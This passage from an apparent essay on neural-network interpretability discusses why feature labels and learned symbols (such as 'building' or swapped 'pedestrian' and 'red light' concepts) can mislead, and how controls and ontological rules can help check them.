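A reasonable reply is that random networks still pass on information about their input. If the word "Wednesday" enters as a distinctive set of numbers, it usually leaves a distinctive trace in later layers, even after random multiplications. A feature that responds to "Wednesday" is then correctly named, but the name isn't evidence of what the network has learned. The result is therefore a stronger objection to the scores than to the autoencoders. A simple control is to run the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the network as well. If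 the copy gives equally good labels, their quality is no evidence of learning. More abstract features, such as one for sarcasm in any wording, should be harder to find in the copy.

### What a name adds

Even a stable feature with a tested label can mislead, because readers may assume more from the label than the tests showed. The unit labelled "building" in Dalal and colleagues' first scene classifier responded to other pictures nearly as often as to buildings. Someone who reads "building" will think of something with walls and a roof that people made and can enter. They may therefore expect the unit to respond to a cottage and a skyscraper but not to a cliff. If the unit actually responds to straight vertical edges, the cliff might activate it and the cottage might not.

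People are especially likely to trust names in formal rules. Marconato and colleagues note that people tend to assume a symbol called "pedestrian" means pedestrian, because it does in an ordinary logic program, where the programmer defines it. Here, a network determines when the symbol is true. The mistake can also affect other software. For example, a verification program might prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true. For the swapped model, that proof would be correct, but it would only show that the car stops at red lights.

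A compromise between names and bare unit numbers is to print the evidence beside the name, for example "building (81% of building pictures, 73% of others)". It also helps to test the name's implications on new examples, which for "building" could include a ruin, a doll's house, a cliff and a view from inside a room. If the unit fails on these, a clumsier name such as "tall vertical edges" may be more accurate.

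### Would an ontology have prevented these failures?

An ontology would have helped with only some of these failures. It defines what a symbol means to people and how it relates to other symbols, but it does not show whether the network uses the symbol in the same way.

| Failure | What an ontology could have done |
|---|---|
| "Bed" and "pillow" fit equally well | Stated that a bed needs no pillow, which suggests a test picture but doesn't show which one the network uses |
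| Pedestrians and red lights swapped | Supplied the constraint that red excludes green, which exposes the swap if the right pictures are available |
| Digits merged into odd and even | Very little, since the merging also occurred with the correct rule |
| Imperfect tic-tac-toe formula | Supplied the winning lines, so that nobody had to learn them |
| Different latent features in each run | Given them comparable names, without making them more stable |
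| Readable features in a random network | Nothing |
| Misleading associations of "building" | Made them worse, by letting a program derive further false statements |

For example, if an ontology states that every building is man-made, and a unit's activation is taken to mean "contains a building", a reasoner may conclude that a picture of a cliff contains something man-made if the picture activates the unit.

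Where background knowledge did help, it was through rules that treat concepts differently. Bizzaro and Daniele's second image task shows this well. They generated 2,048 examples, each with an aerial picture and seven facts such as wind and humidity, and trained a network to predict the risk of wildfire. One part of the correct rule was

fuel = forest ∨ (dry vegetation ∧ wind)

Given the full rule, the network learned to recognise forest and dry vegetation with high accuracy, although it received labels only for the fire risk. Unlike pedestrians and red lights in the driving rule, forest and dry vegetation are not interchangeable, because a network that swapped them would miss the fuel in a forest on a calm day. Bizzaro and Daniele found that performance improved as they supplied more of the rule.

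None of this requires a complete ontology. Someone explaining a finished network can't use such a rule to change the network's concepts, but can use it to check the concepts' labels. If the units labelled "red light" and "green light" are both active on a picture with a single traffic light, at least one label or cut-off is wrong. A grower who knows that two leaf diseases never occur on the same crop could check a disease classifier in the same way. The check needs one sentence of expert knowledge and no labelled pictures, but it can't detect that two labels have been swapped if the rule treats them alike.
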